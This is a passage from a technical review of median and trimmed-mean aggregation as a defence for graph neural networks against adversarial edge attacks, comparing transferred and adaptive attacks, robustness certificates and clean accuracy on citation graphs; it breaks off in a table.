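The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives some idea of how much a network can gain just by differing from the attacker's stand-in model. In this benchmark, PR-BCD, an attack that optimises over random blocks of possible edges, used a GCN as its stand-in. It beat Nettack at every budget against a GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but no longer beat even a simple gradient attack against three undefended networks with other kinds of aggregation.

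GraphSAGE usually aggregates with a mean, so its breakdown point is as low as any, but it was the most resistant of the four undefended networks. Poisoning with Nettack misled it on 48% of targets, averaged over three citation graphs and five budgets, compared with 53% to 57% for the others. An architecture not designed as a defence can therefore look several percentage points more robust than a GCN.

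Transferred attacks weaken further against defended networks. Ngo and colleagues included a deliberately naive attack that uses no model. To add an edge, it draws some papers at random and links the target to the one with the most neighbours, whereas attacks on a GCN tend to choose papers with few neighbours. On homophilous graphs, it was the weakest of seven attacks against undefended networks. Against defended networks, it was the best attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings, ahead of all the methods that had optimised their edges on an undefended model. A low success rate for Nettack may therefore reflect Nettack's limitations more than the strength of the defence.

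Wu, Cui and colleagues propose measuring this loss as the accuracy under the transferred attack minus the accuracy under an attack computed on the model itself, with the difference divided by the second accuracy. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the second accuracy for MedianGCN, so their figures are upper bounds on its robustness and may be loose.

### As many changed edges as true neighbours

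*GUARD* tests MedianGCN again with more attacks, but the test is not independent, since Jintang Li and Liang Chen worked on both studies. Li and colleagues again attacked 1,000 random test papers after training, but set each paper's budget to its degree. They used five attacks, all with a GCN or its linear version as the stand-in: Nettack; FGA and IG, which choose edges by their gradients; SGA, which does the same within a small part of the graph around the target; and RBCD, the block-based attack described above.

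These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Cora, SGA | Cora, FGA | Cora, IG | Cora, RBCD | Cora, Nettack | Pubmed, SGA | Pubmed, FGA | Pubmed, IG | Pubmed, RBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| GCN with Jaccard filter | 30.1 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 35.4 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| ElasticGNN | 35.5 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 29.5 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
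| MedianGCN | 34.9 | 35.1 | 42.3 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 52.3 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 |
| Soft Median | 35.2 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 32.9 | 51.6 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 55.3 |
| GNNGuard | 59.9 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 66.2 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| GCN with GUARD | 81.7 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 71.3 | 56.4 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 71.9 |

MedianGCN beats the GCN by 21 to 27 percentage points on Cora and by about 48 to 50 on Pubmed. For every attack in the table, the lead is larger than the difference in architecture alone would suggest, judging by GraphSAGE.

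The budget makes this test unusually informative about the breakdown point, because a direct attack can bring the median close to that point at the target but never reach it. A paper with $d$ neighbours has $d+1$ clean inputs, counting itself. If the attacker adds $d$ edges, clean inputs still outnumber false ones by one. If the attacker deletes $a$ true edges and adds $d-a$ false ones, $d+1-a$ clean inputs remain against $d-a$ false ones, and the difference is again one. Every entry of the median therefore stays within the range of the clean values. In the second layer, inputs that are not false neighbours also have a majority of one.

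MedianGCN still misclassified about 58% to 69% of the papers in Cora, whereas without an attack it would get only a small minority wrong. Most of these errors occurred while the guarantee held. As in the earlier example, the shift was limited but still changed the class. When $d$ of $2d+1$ inputs are false and all lie on one side of the clean values, the median is the most extreme clean value on that side. In a small neighbourhood, that value can easily favour the wrong topic.

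Chen and colleagues measured a lower weighted accuracy for the median on Pubmed than on Cora, while in the table above MedianGCN does much better on Pubmed. The different budgets probably explain this. Nearly two thirds of the papers in Pubmed have at most two neighbours, so with a budget of up to five edges, the changed edges can outnumber the original neighbours. When the budget equals the degree, only one or two edges are changed for these papers.

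MedianGCN compares less well with other defences. GNNGuard, which gives little or no weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar vectors, was ahead of MedianGCN under every attack, by 19 to 28 points on Cora. The Soft Median was ahead under eight of the nine attacks, though by no more than 4.5 points. Another defence, which runs an ordinary GCN on a low-rank approximation of the graph, scored between 65% and 78% on Cora, but it lowered accuracy somewhat when there was no attack.

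GUARD itself does best, but its high scores depend on the use of transfer attacks as much as the median's do, and perhaps more. GUARD computes a list of papers that attacks on a GCN are likely to choose, 200 on Cora and 500 on Pubmed, and deletes any edge between the target and a paper on the list. An attacker who knew about the list would choose other papers.

MedianGCN ran out of memory on the two larger graphs, arXiv and Reddit, on a 24 GB graphics processor. The Soft Median ran on both and can serve as a rough substitute. On Reddit, where the average node has about 100 neighbours, it classified 74% to 79% of the targets correctly, compared with about 3% for the GCN. False edges were still only just in the minority. The larger number of inputs may well have helped, as Geisler and colleagues suspected in 2020, but the graphs differ in too many other ways for this to be certain.

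### Random edges and noisy features

Zhu and Lan (2026) tested robustness without an attack algorithm. They deleted a random 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the edges within classes, and added edges between classes amounting to 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the original number. They also added normally distributed noise to every feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.0. The four levels of deletion, four of addition and two of noise give 32 combinations, which matches the number of settings they report. Every setting therefore seems to include noise, and two seem to include only noise.

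They ranked six models from 1 (best) to 6 (worst) in each setting and averaged the ranks over thirteen graphs. They used accuracy to rank the models on eleven graphs and a related measure on the other two. MedianGCN had an average rank of 3.83 and the GCN 4.76. Their proposed expectile network came first with 1.88.

MedianGCN ranked above the GCN on eleven of the thirteen graphs, including Cora (3.91 against 5.27) and several heterophilic ones, such as squirrel, a network of linked web pages (2.69 against 5.03). One of the two exceptions, "questions", is an artefact because MedianGCN ran out of memory there. Its rank of 5.50 is the rank assigned to two models that tie for the last two places.

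The other exception, amazon-ratings, is genuine. The GCN had an average rank of 2.41 and MedianGCN 5.20, although MedianGCN was more accurate on the undamaged graph. Zhu and Lan don't explain this reversal. The noise could be one reason, because the mean is more precise than the median when errors are independent and normal. With five inputs, the median's variance is about 1.4 times the mean's. But the same noise was present on the eleven graphs where the median did better, so it can't be the whole explanation.

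These results are weak evidence about attackers, because random links between classes do much less harm per edge than optimised ones, as Zügner and Günnemann found when they compared such a baseline with Metattack. Ranks also do not show the size of a difference, so a model that is always 0.1 points better gets the same rank as one that is always 20 points better. The study does cover many more kinds of graph than the earlier tests, and the median had an advantage over the GCN on most of them.

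### The choice of targets and the tuning of models

The choice of target nodes can greatly change these results. Many studies follow the original Nettack experiments and choose 40 correctly classified nodes: the 10 classified most confidently, the 10 classified least confidently, and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this leaves out most nodes with many neighbours. They used 50 targets, adding the 10 nodes with the highest degree and the 10 with the lowest, and reducing the random ones to 10.

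Taking degree into account lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 15 on Pubmed. In one case, PR-BCD with three edges against a GCN on Pubmed, the difference was 26 points. The reason is that vulnerability depends strongly on degree. Averaged over four undefended networks and three strong attacks, the share of targets that the attacks misled was as follows:

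| Neighbours of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 31% |
| 9 | 29% | 12% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both chose their targets at random, which is a fair way to estimate accuracy over a whole graph, and with 1,000 targets the sampling error is small. But a random sample from a citation graph consists mostly of papers with few neighbours, so the measured accuracies are weak evidence about hubs. The median can withstand many more false edges at a hub, but the GCN's predictions are also much harder to change there, so the median's lead over the GCN could be larger or smaller.

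Tuning matters too, though less. Ngo and colleagues compared networks with settings tuned on validation data to networks with settings fixed in advance. Tuning changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 points on average, and by up to 19. Tuned networks were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes less vulnerable on Pubmed. Effects of this size could not cancel MedianGCN's lead over the GCN on Pubmed in the *GUARD* experiment, but they could easily reverse the order of MedianGCN and the Soft Median.

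MedianGCN's results under this stricter procedure would be useful, but none of the benchmark's nine defences uses a median. The benchmark involved 453,461 training runs, about 354,500 of them for tuning. Ngo and colleagues list Chen and colleagues' work among other methods with robust aggregation, but they chose ElasticGNN and RUNG to represent that category.

With one edge changed after training, the seven attacks misled a GCN on an average of 27% of targets in Cora, ElasticGNN on 22%, RUNG on 19%, and GNNGuard on 7%. In the *GUARD* experiment, MedianGCN was about as accurate as ElasticGNN on Cora, so its lead over a GCN might also be modest against these attacks. But the lead could be larger, because a median copes best with a single changed edge and MedianGCN was far more accurate than ElasticGNN on Pubmed.

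The 2025 paper on GOttack, one of the seven attacks, did include tests on MedianGCN. Ngo and colleagues point out that those tests used fixed settings, were not repeated over different random splits of the data, and used targets chosen in the old way, without regard to degree.

The lack of poisoning tests is the larger gap. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only evasion, and Chen and colleagues left attacks on the whole graph to future work. Wu, Cui and colleagues ran Metattack and Nettack as poisoning attacks on eight architectures, and Ngo and colleagues ran all seven of their attacks as both evasion and poisoning, but neither study included median aggregation. Metattack does most of its harm through the weights that the network learns, so good results under evasion are a poor guide to MedianGCN's robustness to Metattack.

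These experiments also leave out node injection, where the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features. This attack comes closest to the assumption behind the breakdown point, because the false inputs no longer have to be real papers with ordinary word lists. A median should easily discard extreme features, but the attacker can also choose inconspicuous ones.

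## Adaptive attacks and certified robustness

None of the attacks on MedianGCN so far took the median into account, so the results may overstate its robustness. Adaptive attacks, which do, give a tighter upper bound on robustness. Certificates give a lower bound by proving that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Most of the evidence below concerns the Soft Median and the Soft Medoid, and the hard median appears only in a set of certificates from 2020.

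### What a transferred attack misses

An attack can succeed much less often when its edges are chosen on one network and used against another, even if the two differ only slightly. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD, which they ran directly on the network under attack, with SGA, which chooses its edges on a linear GCN and was also used in the *GUARD* experiment. On arXiv, a graph of about 169,000 papers, each attack could change a quarter as many edges as the target had neighbours. Against the linear GCN, SGA succeeded on 83% of targets and PR-BCD on 91%. Against an ordinary GCN, SGA succeeded on only 58%, while PR-BCD reached 92%.

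The pattern was less regular on Cora-ML. When the budget equalled the target's degree, SGA trailed by 2 points on the linear network and 14 on the GCN, but with half that budget it trailed by 14 points on both. Transfer does not always weaken an attack much, but it could weaken one more on a median network, which resembles a linear GCN much less than an ordinary GCN does.

### When the gradient is zero

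A gradient-based attack does not solve the problem even when it is run directly on the median. Such an attack measures how the output changes as the weight $w$ of a false edge rises from 0 to 1.

The node in the earlier example has clean inputs −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Their median is 0.2, and a false neighbour with a value of −5 changes it to −0.15. If the false edge has weight $w$, the weighted median stays at 0.2 for every $w$ below 1 and jumps to −0.15 when $w$ reaches 1. The gradient at $w=0$ is therefore zero, even though adding the edge at full weight flips the sign of the output. The weighted mean of the same inputs is $(0.3-5w)/(5+w)$, which falls as soon as $w$ rises above zero.

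A gradient-based attack on a median network can thus fail because the gradients give it no useful signal, even though harmful edges exist. The same problem had already appeared in image recognition. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite a 2018 study that broke seven of nine image defences. Those seven had appeared strong because their gradients were useless to an attacker.

Geisler and colleagues note that their attacks need a network that is at least approximately differentiable. The Soft Medoid and Soft Median meet this condition, so they are easier to test fairly, but they may look weaker than the hard median simply because the attacks work properly on them. A fair test of the hard median would need a search that does not use gradients, such as the exhaustive one-edge search that Chen and colleagues ran on the GCN but not on MedianGCN.

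Other designs can also be hard to attack adaptively. Hou and colleagues left ElasticGNN out of their main comparison because it was unclear how to design such an attack against it.

### Seven defences under direct attack

The study by Mujkanovic and colleagues was a turning point for the field, because until then hardly anyone who proposed a defence for GNNs had also attacked it directly. They surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them by how they work, and chose seven to cover the range before running any experiments. The survey lists the work on MedianGCN and TrimmedGCN under robust aggregation, but the only defence tested from this category was the Soft Median combined with diffusion, so the study has no measurements of the hard median. Three of the study's four authors, Geisler, Günnemann and Bojchevski, had helped to design the Soft Median and were therefore attacking their own work.

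They tuned the defences and the undefended GCN for robustness, ran several attacks on each, and kept whichever did the most damage at each budget. (One of their two graphs goes by the name of Cora-ML, but its 2,485 papers and 5,069 links match the graph that other studies call Cora.)

For attacks on the whole graph, they compared each defence with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that classifies each paper from its own words and ignores the edges. An attack cannot hurt the MLP by changing edges. Once a GNN's accuracy falls below the MLP's, it would be better to throw the graph away. Let $c(b)$ be the GNN's accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ the accuracy of the MLP, and $b_0$ the budget at which the two are equal. The score is the area between them,

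$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

scaled so that 0 means no better than the MLP and 1 means perfect accuracy.

Compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, the adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average across whole-graph and single-node attacks. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. The low-rank approximation of the graph did worst, with its accuracy falling to 9% when an evasion attack changed 5% of the edges.

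The Soft Median kept part of its advantage. These are its scores under whole-graph attacks on the graph called Cora-ML:

| Timing of the attack | GCN, attacked directly | Soft Median, attack built for the GCN | Soft Median, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Poisoning | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The Soft Median is almost twice as robust as the GCN against the transferred evasion attack, but only about 40% more robust when attacked directly. It has no advantage under poisoning. This fits the earlier finding that poisoning does most of its harm through the weights a network learns, which robust aggregation protects only indirectly.

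The ranking of defences also changed. GNNGuard scored 0.39 under the evasion attack built for the GCN, almost the same as the Soft Median. It scored only 0.15 under an attack built for GNNGuard itself, worse than having no defence.

Mujkanovic and colleagues plot their results for single-node attacks without giving exact figures. Most defences gave little or no improvement over the GCN. Only the Soft Median and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, stayed more robust in some settings, and both gained less than their original papers reported. (The text uses the name "Soft-Medoid-GCN", but the only robust aggregation tested was the Soft Median.) Their single-node poisoning attacks reused the edges found by evasion attacks, so these were a milder test.

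Deletions made up 2.3% of the edge changes in the strongest single-node attacks on the GCN and 17.3% in those on the Soft Median. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that attacks on the Soft Median linked nodes of the same class more often than attacks on the GCN did, and that in the single-node attacks the linked papers had more similar word lists.

As the theory predicts, the false neighbours were less conspicuous when the attack targeted a robust aggregation. Added edges still made up more than four fifths of the changes.

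The comparison with the GCN probably still overstates the defences' relative robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that many researchers have developed attacks specifically for the GCN, so its measured robustness is likely to be closer to its true robustness. The Soft Median was also not tested against a search that tries every relevant edge, because running the search with diffusion would have taken too long. This search was often the strongest single-node attack on the other networks.

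### Single nodes and large budgets

Hou and colleagues give exact figures for single-node evasion attacks on Cora-ML. They attacked each network directly with projected gradient descent. The budget is relative to the target's degree, so at 100% the attack may change as many edges as the target has. The table gives the percentage of targets still classified correctly:

| Network | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
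|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Soft Median | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| RUNG with a plain distance penalty | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The Soft Median does far better than the GCN at moderate budgets, and at a budget of 50% it classifies five times as many targets correctly. This is the best evidence that the advantage of robust aggregation is more than an artefact of transferred attacks. However, the Soft Median only matches the MLP at a budget of 20%, and the MLP is clearly better at higher budgets.

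The three $\ell_1$-based networks (the Soft Median, TWIRLS and RUNG with a plain distance penalty) have nearly the same accuracy at attack budgets of 20% and 50%. They differ more at 100%, but each network's accuracy also varied by 8 to 11 points between the five random splits of the data, so their order there means little. The Soft Median is slightly more accurate at 200% than at 150%, a sign that the attack did not find the worst case, since a perfect attack could leave the extra budget unused.

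GNNGuard shows most clearly that results under transferred attacks may not hold under direct attack. In the *GUARD* experiment, where the budget also equalled the degree, it beat the Soft Median on Cora by 17 to 27 points, but under direct attack it is 33 points behind. This is a large reversal, although the two experiments differ in other ways too. MedianGCN's figures in *GUARD* were close to the Soft Median's, but the two may not be close under direct attack.

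The gaps are smaller when the attack targets the whole graph. These are accuracies in percent on Cora-ML, where the MLP reached 65.0%:

| Share of edges changed | GCN | Soft Median | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| 10% | 69.6 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| 20% | 60.9 | 69.5 | 71.8 |
| 30% | 54.2 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| 40% | 48.4 | 58.1 | 65.1 |

Interpolating between the rows suggests that the GCN becomes less accurate than the MLP when about 15% of the edges have changed, and the Soft Median when about 27% have. Robust aggregation therefore keeps the graph worth using under larger attacks. With 10% of the edges changed, the Soft Median leads the GCN by 5.9 points. It led by 10 to 14 points in the 2021 experiments, which used transferred attacks and different training data.

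RUNG and the Soft Median perform almost equally at attack budgets up to 10%. The bias that builds up with each false neighbour, which RUNG's penalty is meant to avoid, therefore seems to matter little at budgets of a few percent. At 40%, RUNG performs about as well as the MLP, as one would expect if it were classifying each paper from its own words.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that, averaged over all their experiments, the number of edges a direct attack needed to mislead a network about a node was usually proportional to the node's degree. A budget of 100% of the degree misled the networks on about the same share of targets with one neighbour as with five. Most of these networks use a weighted mean, so in practice extra neighbours protect a mean as well, even though its breakdown count is one added edge at any degree.

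### Graphs with millions of nodes

Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes in two much larger graphs, again running the attack directly on the network. Both the defended and undefended networks were versions of PPRGo, which aggregates once over a wide neighbourhood.

On Products, with a budget of half the target's degree, the attack succeeded on about 90% of targets without the Soft Median and on 1% with it. On Papers100M, a graph of 111 million nodes, the attack had a budget of a quarter of the target's degree and succeeded on about 90% of targets without the Soft Median and 30% with it.

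The result on Products is much stronger than any on the small graphs. An average node in Products has about 50 neighbours, so a budget of half the degree allows 25 false ones. These make up at most a third of all the inputs, which leaves the Soft Median enough clean ones to identify typical vectors. This supports the suspicion that small neighbourhoods, more than the principle of robust aggregation, limit its success on Cora. The result may overstate the defence's robustness, though, because it comes from a single attack algorithm, run by its designers. On the small graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues later found stronger attacks on the Soft Median than its designers had. Geisler and colleagues warn that their defence "can provide a false sense of robustness".

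### Certificates from random copies of the graph

A certificate holds even if nobody has found the best attack. Geisler and colleagues computed certificates in 2020 with randomised smoothing, which makes many random copies of the graph, adding each missing edge with probability $p_a$ and deleting each existing one with probability $p_d$. It runs the trained network on every copy and takes a majority vote on each node's class. The network and this vote together form the smoothed model. If an attacker changes a few edges, the random copies still resemble those of the original graph, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. A prediction is certified when its majority is too large for any such shift to overturn. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which this holds, with separate counts for additions and deletions.

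The method uses only the network's predictions, so zero gradients cannot distort the result. This makes it a fairer test of the hard median than a gradient-based attack.

Additions are much harder to certify than deletions, partly because of the random noise, for example when $p_a$ is 0.001 and $p_d$ is 0.4.

- If the attacker deletes an edge, the share of copies without it rises from 40% to 99.9%, a factor of about 2.5. In the worst case, every wrong vote comes from copies without the edge, and wrong votes become 2.5 times as common. A majority of about 80% is enough to survive this.
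- If the attacker adds an edge, the share of copies that contain it rises from 0.1% to 60%, a factor of 600. Only a majority of more than 99.9% is safe.

To compare networks by a single number, Geisler and colleagues define the accumulated certifications. Let $R(r_a,r_d)$ be the share of nodes that the smoothed model classifies correctly and whose class provably stays the same under any $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions. The score is

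$$-R(0,0)+\sum_{r_a,r_d}R(r_a,r_d).$$

$R(0,0)$ is the smoothed model's accuracy, so the formula leaves it out. The score is the average number of certified combinations per node. A node certified only against one deletion, two deletions or one addition contributes 3.

These are the results on Cora-ML:

| Network | Additions and deletions | Additions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 0.21 | 4.42 |
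| Diffusion (GDC) | 1.98 | 0.20 | 4.33 |
| Diffusion with coordinate-wise median | 2.38 | 0.32 | 4.61 |
| Diffusion with Medoid | 4.05 | 0.51 | 4.62 |
| Diffusion with Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 4.31 | 0.52 | 4.71 |
| Diffusion with Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 5.60 | 0.66 | 4.91 |
| APPNP | 3.37 | 0.39 | 4.61 |

(The combined score can be lower than the score for deletions only because the noise differs. To certify additions, the random copies must also contain added edges.)

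The hard median's combined score is 20% higher than plain diffusion's, and its score for edge additions is 60% higher. The Soft Medoid at $T=0.2$ nearly triples the combined score. On Citeseer, it reaches 4.69, compared with 1.24 for an ordinary GCN.

The guarantees against added edges are weak. The score for additions only is the average number of added edges that a paper can provably withstand, counting misclassified papers as zero. It is 0.32 with the hard median, so at most 32% of papers have a guarantee against even one added edge. With the best Soft Medoid, at most 66% do. Papers without a guarantee may still withstand added edges, especially as the method makes additions so hard to certify.

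### Why equal breakdown points give unequal certificates

The coordinate-wise median, the Medoid and the Soft Medoid all have a breakdown point of 1/2 for large samples, but their combined scores range from 2.38 to 5.60. The breakdown point describes resistance to infinitely distant outliers, while the certificate tests whether the predicted class stays the same when random papers from the same graph are added to the neighbourhood.

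With the example noise, an average paper in Cora-ML would gain about 2.8 random neighbours in each copy and keep about 3.4 of its 5.7 true ones. For a paper with a single true neighbour, the random ones would usually outnumber the clean inputs. A certificate against additions then requires the classifier to give the same answer on nearly every copy, so an aggregation whose output hardly varies has an advantage.

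Almost any new neighbour shifts the median a little, whereas the Medoid's output stays the same as long as the same input remains the most central. This may explain the large gap between the two. Among correctly classified papers, the Medoid has larger average certified radii than the Soft Medoid at $T=1$ (0.73 against 0.66 for additions, and 6.28 against 5.70 for deletions). The Medoid's total score is lower because it classifies fewer papers correctly.

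The Medoid and the median both have sparse gradients, so sparse gradients alone cannot explain why the Medoid does so much better than the median. Their sparse gradients may help explain why the Soft Medoid does better than both. Geisler and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

APPNP, an undefended network, scores each paper from its own words and then repeatedly averages these scores over the graph, mixing each paper's original score back in at every step. Although it uses a weighted mean, its certificates are better than the hard median's, both in the combined score and for additions alone. Keeping a paper's own features in the calculation can evidently matter more than raising the breakdown point.

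But in the direct attacks by Hou and colleagues, APPNP classified only 50.0% of single targets correctly at a budget of 20%, compared with 72.7% for the Soft Median. A model with good certificates can therefore still perform poorly under attack, at least at budgets well beyond the certified radius.

A certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on many randomly changed copies of the graph. Running the network once on the actual graph, as is normal, gives no guarantee. Geisler and colleagues thought the voting might be too slow for large graphs. The guarantee covers evasion but not poisoning, since the method starts from a trained network. The scores are still indirect evidence about the original network because, as Geisler and colleagues note, the smoothed model can be robust only if the original network still predicts well after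 small random changes.

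## Accuracy on unattacked graphs

The sixth premise of the argument for robust aggregation is that the median and the trimmed mean do not reduce accuracy on unattacked graphs. Most graphs a network processes are unattacked, so even a small loss of accuracy on them could outweigh the benefit of protection. Statistical theory gives reason to expect a loss. In measurements, accuracy falls on some graphs, but on others the median is more accurate than the mean.

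### The median is less precise

If the inputs scatter around a common centre with independent, normally distributed errors, no unbiased estimate of the centre is more precise than the mean. The efficiency of another estimator is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of that estimator. For a large sample of $n$ values, the variance of the median is about $1/(4nf^2)$, where $f$ is the height of the probability density at the centre. A normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ has $f=1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the median's variance is $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for the mean. The median's efficiency is therefore $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, which means a median of 100 values is about as precise as a mean of 64.

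In small samples the loss is a little smaller:

| Inputs | Median | 45% trimmed mean | 20% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| very many | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The median loses less precision relative to the mean on even-sized sets, because it then averages the two middle values. For the five inputs of an average paper in Cora, the median is about as precise as a mean of three and a half inputs. A paper with one neighbour has two inputs, counting itself, and loses no precision because the median of two values is their mean. This holds only if the code averages the two middle values. PyTorch's median function returns the lower one, which for two inputs has an efficiency of 0.73 and is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low.

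Mild trimming would lose little precision by this measure. But Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with $\alpha=0.45$, which makes it as imprecise as the median in small neighbourhoods. They report no accuracies for other values of $\alpha$.

### Proportions and rare words

Having more neighbours would reduce the median's imprecision, which comes from noise, but would not recover the information that the median discards.

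Suppose each input is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for its class and 0 elsewhere. If a node has six inputs of class A and four of class B, the mean is (0.6, 0.4) and the median is (1, 0). With nine inputs of class A and one of class B, the mean is (0.9, 0.1) and the median is still (1, 0). A layer that takes medians can't distinguish these two neighbourhoods.

Liu and Roberts treat the same effect as an advantage. If function evaluations return the true value $\phi$ with probability $q$ and a wrong value $V$ otherwise, their mean tends to $q\phi+(1-q)V$, while their median tends to $\phi$ for every $q$ above one half. Removing $V$ helps if it is an error, but in a neighbourhood $V$ may be the genuine value of 40% of the neighbours, and the classifier could then have used $q$. Liu and Roberts warn that replacing a mean with a median can change the problem being solved, because the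 two estimate different quantities.

The loss is total only if the inputs within each group are identical. Suppose instead that the values of class A are normally distributed and those of class B all lie far below them. The median then falls a sixth of the way up the sorted class A values in the 60/40 neighbourhood and four ninths of the way up in the 90/10 neighbourhood. For large samples, the two medians differ by about 0.8 standard deviations of class A, so the median still retains some information about the proportion.

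A layer that takes medians of the raw word lists loses rare words in the same way. If a word occurs in 30% of the inputs, its median is 0, whereas its mean is 0.3.

The mean also discards information. Zhu and Lan study neighbourhoods where the neighbours' values have nearly the same average for each class but differ in spread. They prove that, under certain conditions and with enough neighbours, a classifier based on expectiles makes fewer errors than the best possible classifier based on the mean. This result does not support using the median, which can miss the same differences in spread. The values −1, 0 and 1 have the same mean and median as −3, 0 and 3. An expectile that gives values above it four times the weight of those below is 0.5 for the first set and 1.5 for the second.

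### Why the cost may not appear

The efficiency figures assume normally distributed errors, but real neighbourhoods contain misleading links even without an attacker. In Cora, about a fifth of the links join papers on different topics. If each link independently has a 0.2 probability of doing so, about 59% of papers with four neighbours have at least one neighbour on another topic.

Here is an invented example of how much this matters. A positive value of one entry indicates the correct topic, and the genuine inputs are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A misleading input has the same standard deviation but is centred on a negative value. The table gives the chance that the aggregate of five inputs is negative, indicating the wrong topic.

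| The five inputs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| One misleading, centred on −1 | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| One misleading, centred on −2 | 18.6% | 11.9% |
| One misleading, centred on −4 | 50.0% | 12.1% |

In a clean neighbourhood, the median more than doubles the error, though the mean's error is low to begin with. With one misleading input, which of the two is more accurate depends on how extreme that input is. If each of the four neighbours is misleading with a probability of 0.2, as in Cora, and misleading inputs centre on −1, the mean is wrong in 11% of cases and the median in 12%. If they centre on −2, the mean is wrong in 21% and the median in 15%. So the median can be more or less accurate than the mean on a graph like Cora, and the two are equally accurate when misleading inputs centre on a fairly ordinary value between −1 and −2.

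The median's efficiency relative to the mean also depends on the shape of the distribution. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the median of five values is 14% more efficient than the mean, and in large samples it is twice as efficient.

Discarding the class proportions among a node's neighbours is often harmless too. On a homophilous graph, the best guess for a node's class is usually the majority class among its neighbours, whether that class makes up 60% or 90% of them. The mean preserves the proportions, but they would only indicate how confident the prediction should be.

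Training can also work around the problem of rare words if the layer multiplies by the matrix $W$ before taking medians. Suppose a topic has ten typical words, and each paper on it contains each word with a probability of 0.3. If the layer takes medians first, a node with five of these papers as inputs has a nonzero median for a given word only 16% of the time. When the layer multiplies first, a column of $W$ can give all ten words a weight of 1, so each paper has a value of about 3, and so does the median. Geisler and colleagues multiply first, as does the GreatX code.

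A less precise estimate does not always lead to a worse result. Liu and Roberts ran an optimisation algorithm on functions with normally distributed noise, where the mean should have its greatest advantage, but the mean, the median, a 10% trimmed mean and a fourth estimator performed about equally well.

### The citation graphs

The claim that accuracy "is not sacrificed" comes from the experiments of Chen and colleagues, who trained each network on 10% of the papers and tested it on 80%. These are their clean accuracies in percent, with the spread over five runs:

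| Graph | GCN | Median | 45% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.60 ± 0.33 | 87.00 ± 0.47 | 87.20 ± 0.10 |
| Cora-ML | 86.00 ± 0.26 | 86.10 ± 0.35 | 85.67 ± 0.12 |
| Citeseer | 71.22 ± 0.47 | 72.40 ± 0.52 | 71.73 ± 0.62 |
| Pubmed | 85.68 ± 0.23 | 85.98 ± 0.30 | 85.20 ± 0.50 |

The median is more accurate than the GCN on all four graphs, by 0.40, 0.10, 1.18 and 0.30 points. The trimmed mean gains 0.60 points on Cora and 0.51 on Citeseer, and loses 0.33 on Cora-ML and 0.48 on Pubmed. Most of these differences are about the size of the spread between runs. Only the median's 1.18-point gain on Citeseer is clearly larger, and it means about 20 more papers classified correctly out of 1,700.

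The last two columns also help in judging the noise. At $\alpha=0.45$ the trimmed mean and the median are the same operation at most nodes, yet their accuracies differ by 0.20 to 0.78 points. A half-point difference from the GCN is therefore weak evidence of a gain or a loss. The results rule out a large loss on these graphs, which is enough to support the claim, but they are too noisy to show a gain, except perhaps on Citeseer.

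Two other studies report results on some of the same graphs. Geisler and colleagues combined the coordinate-wise median with diffusion in 2020 and trained on 20 papers per topic. Zhu and Lan trained MedianGCN on 60% of the nodes. Here are the changes in percentage points, each against the matching network with a weighted mean:

| Graph | Chen and colleagues | Geisler and colleagues | Zhu and Lan |
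|---|---|---|---|
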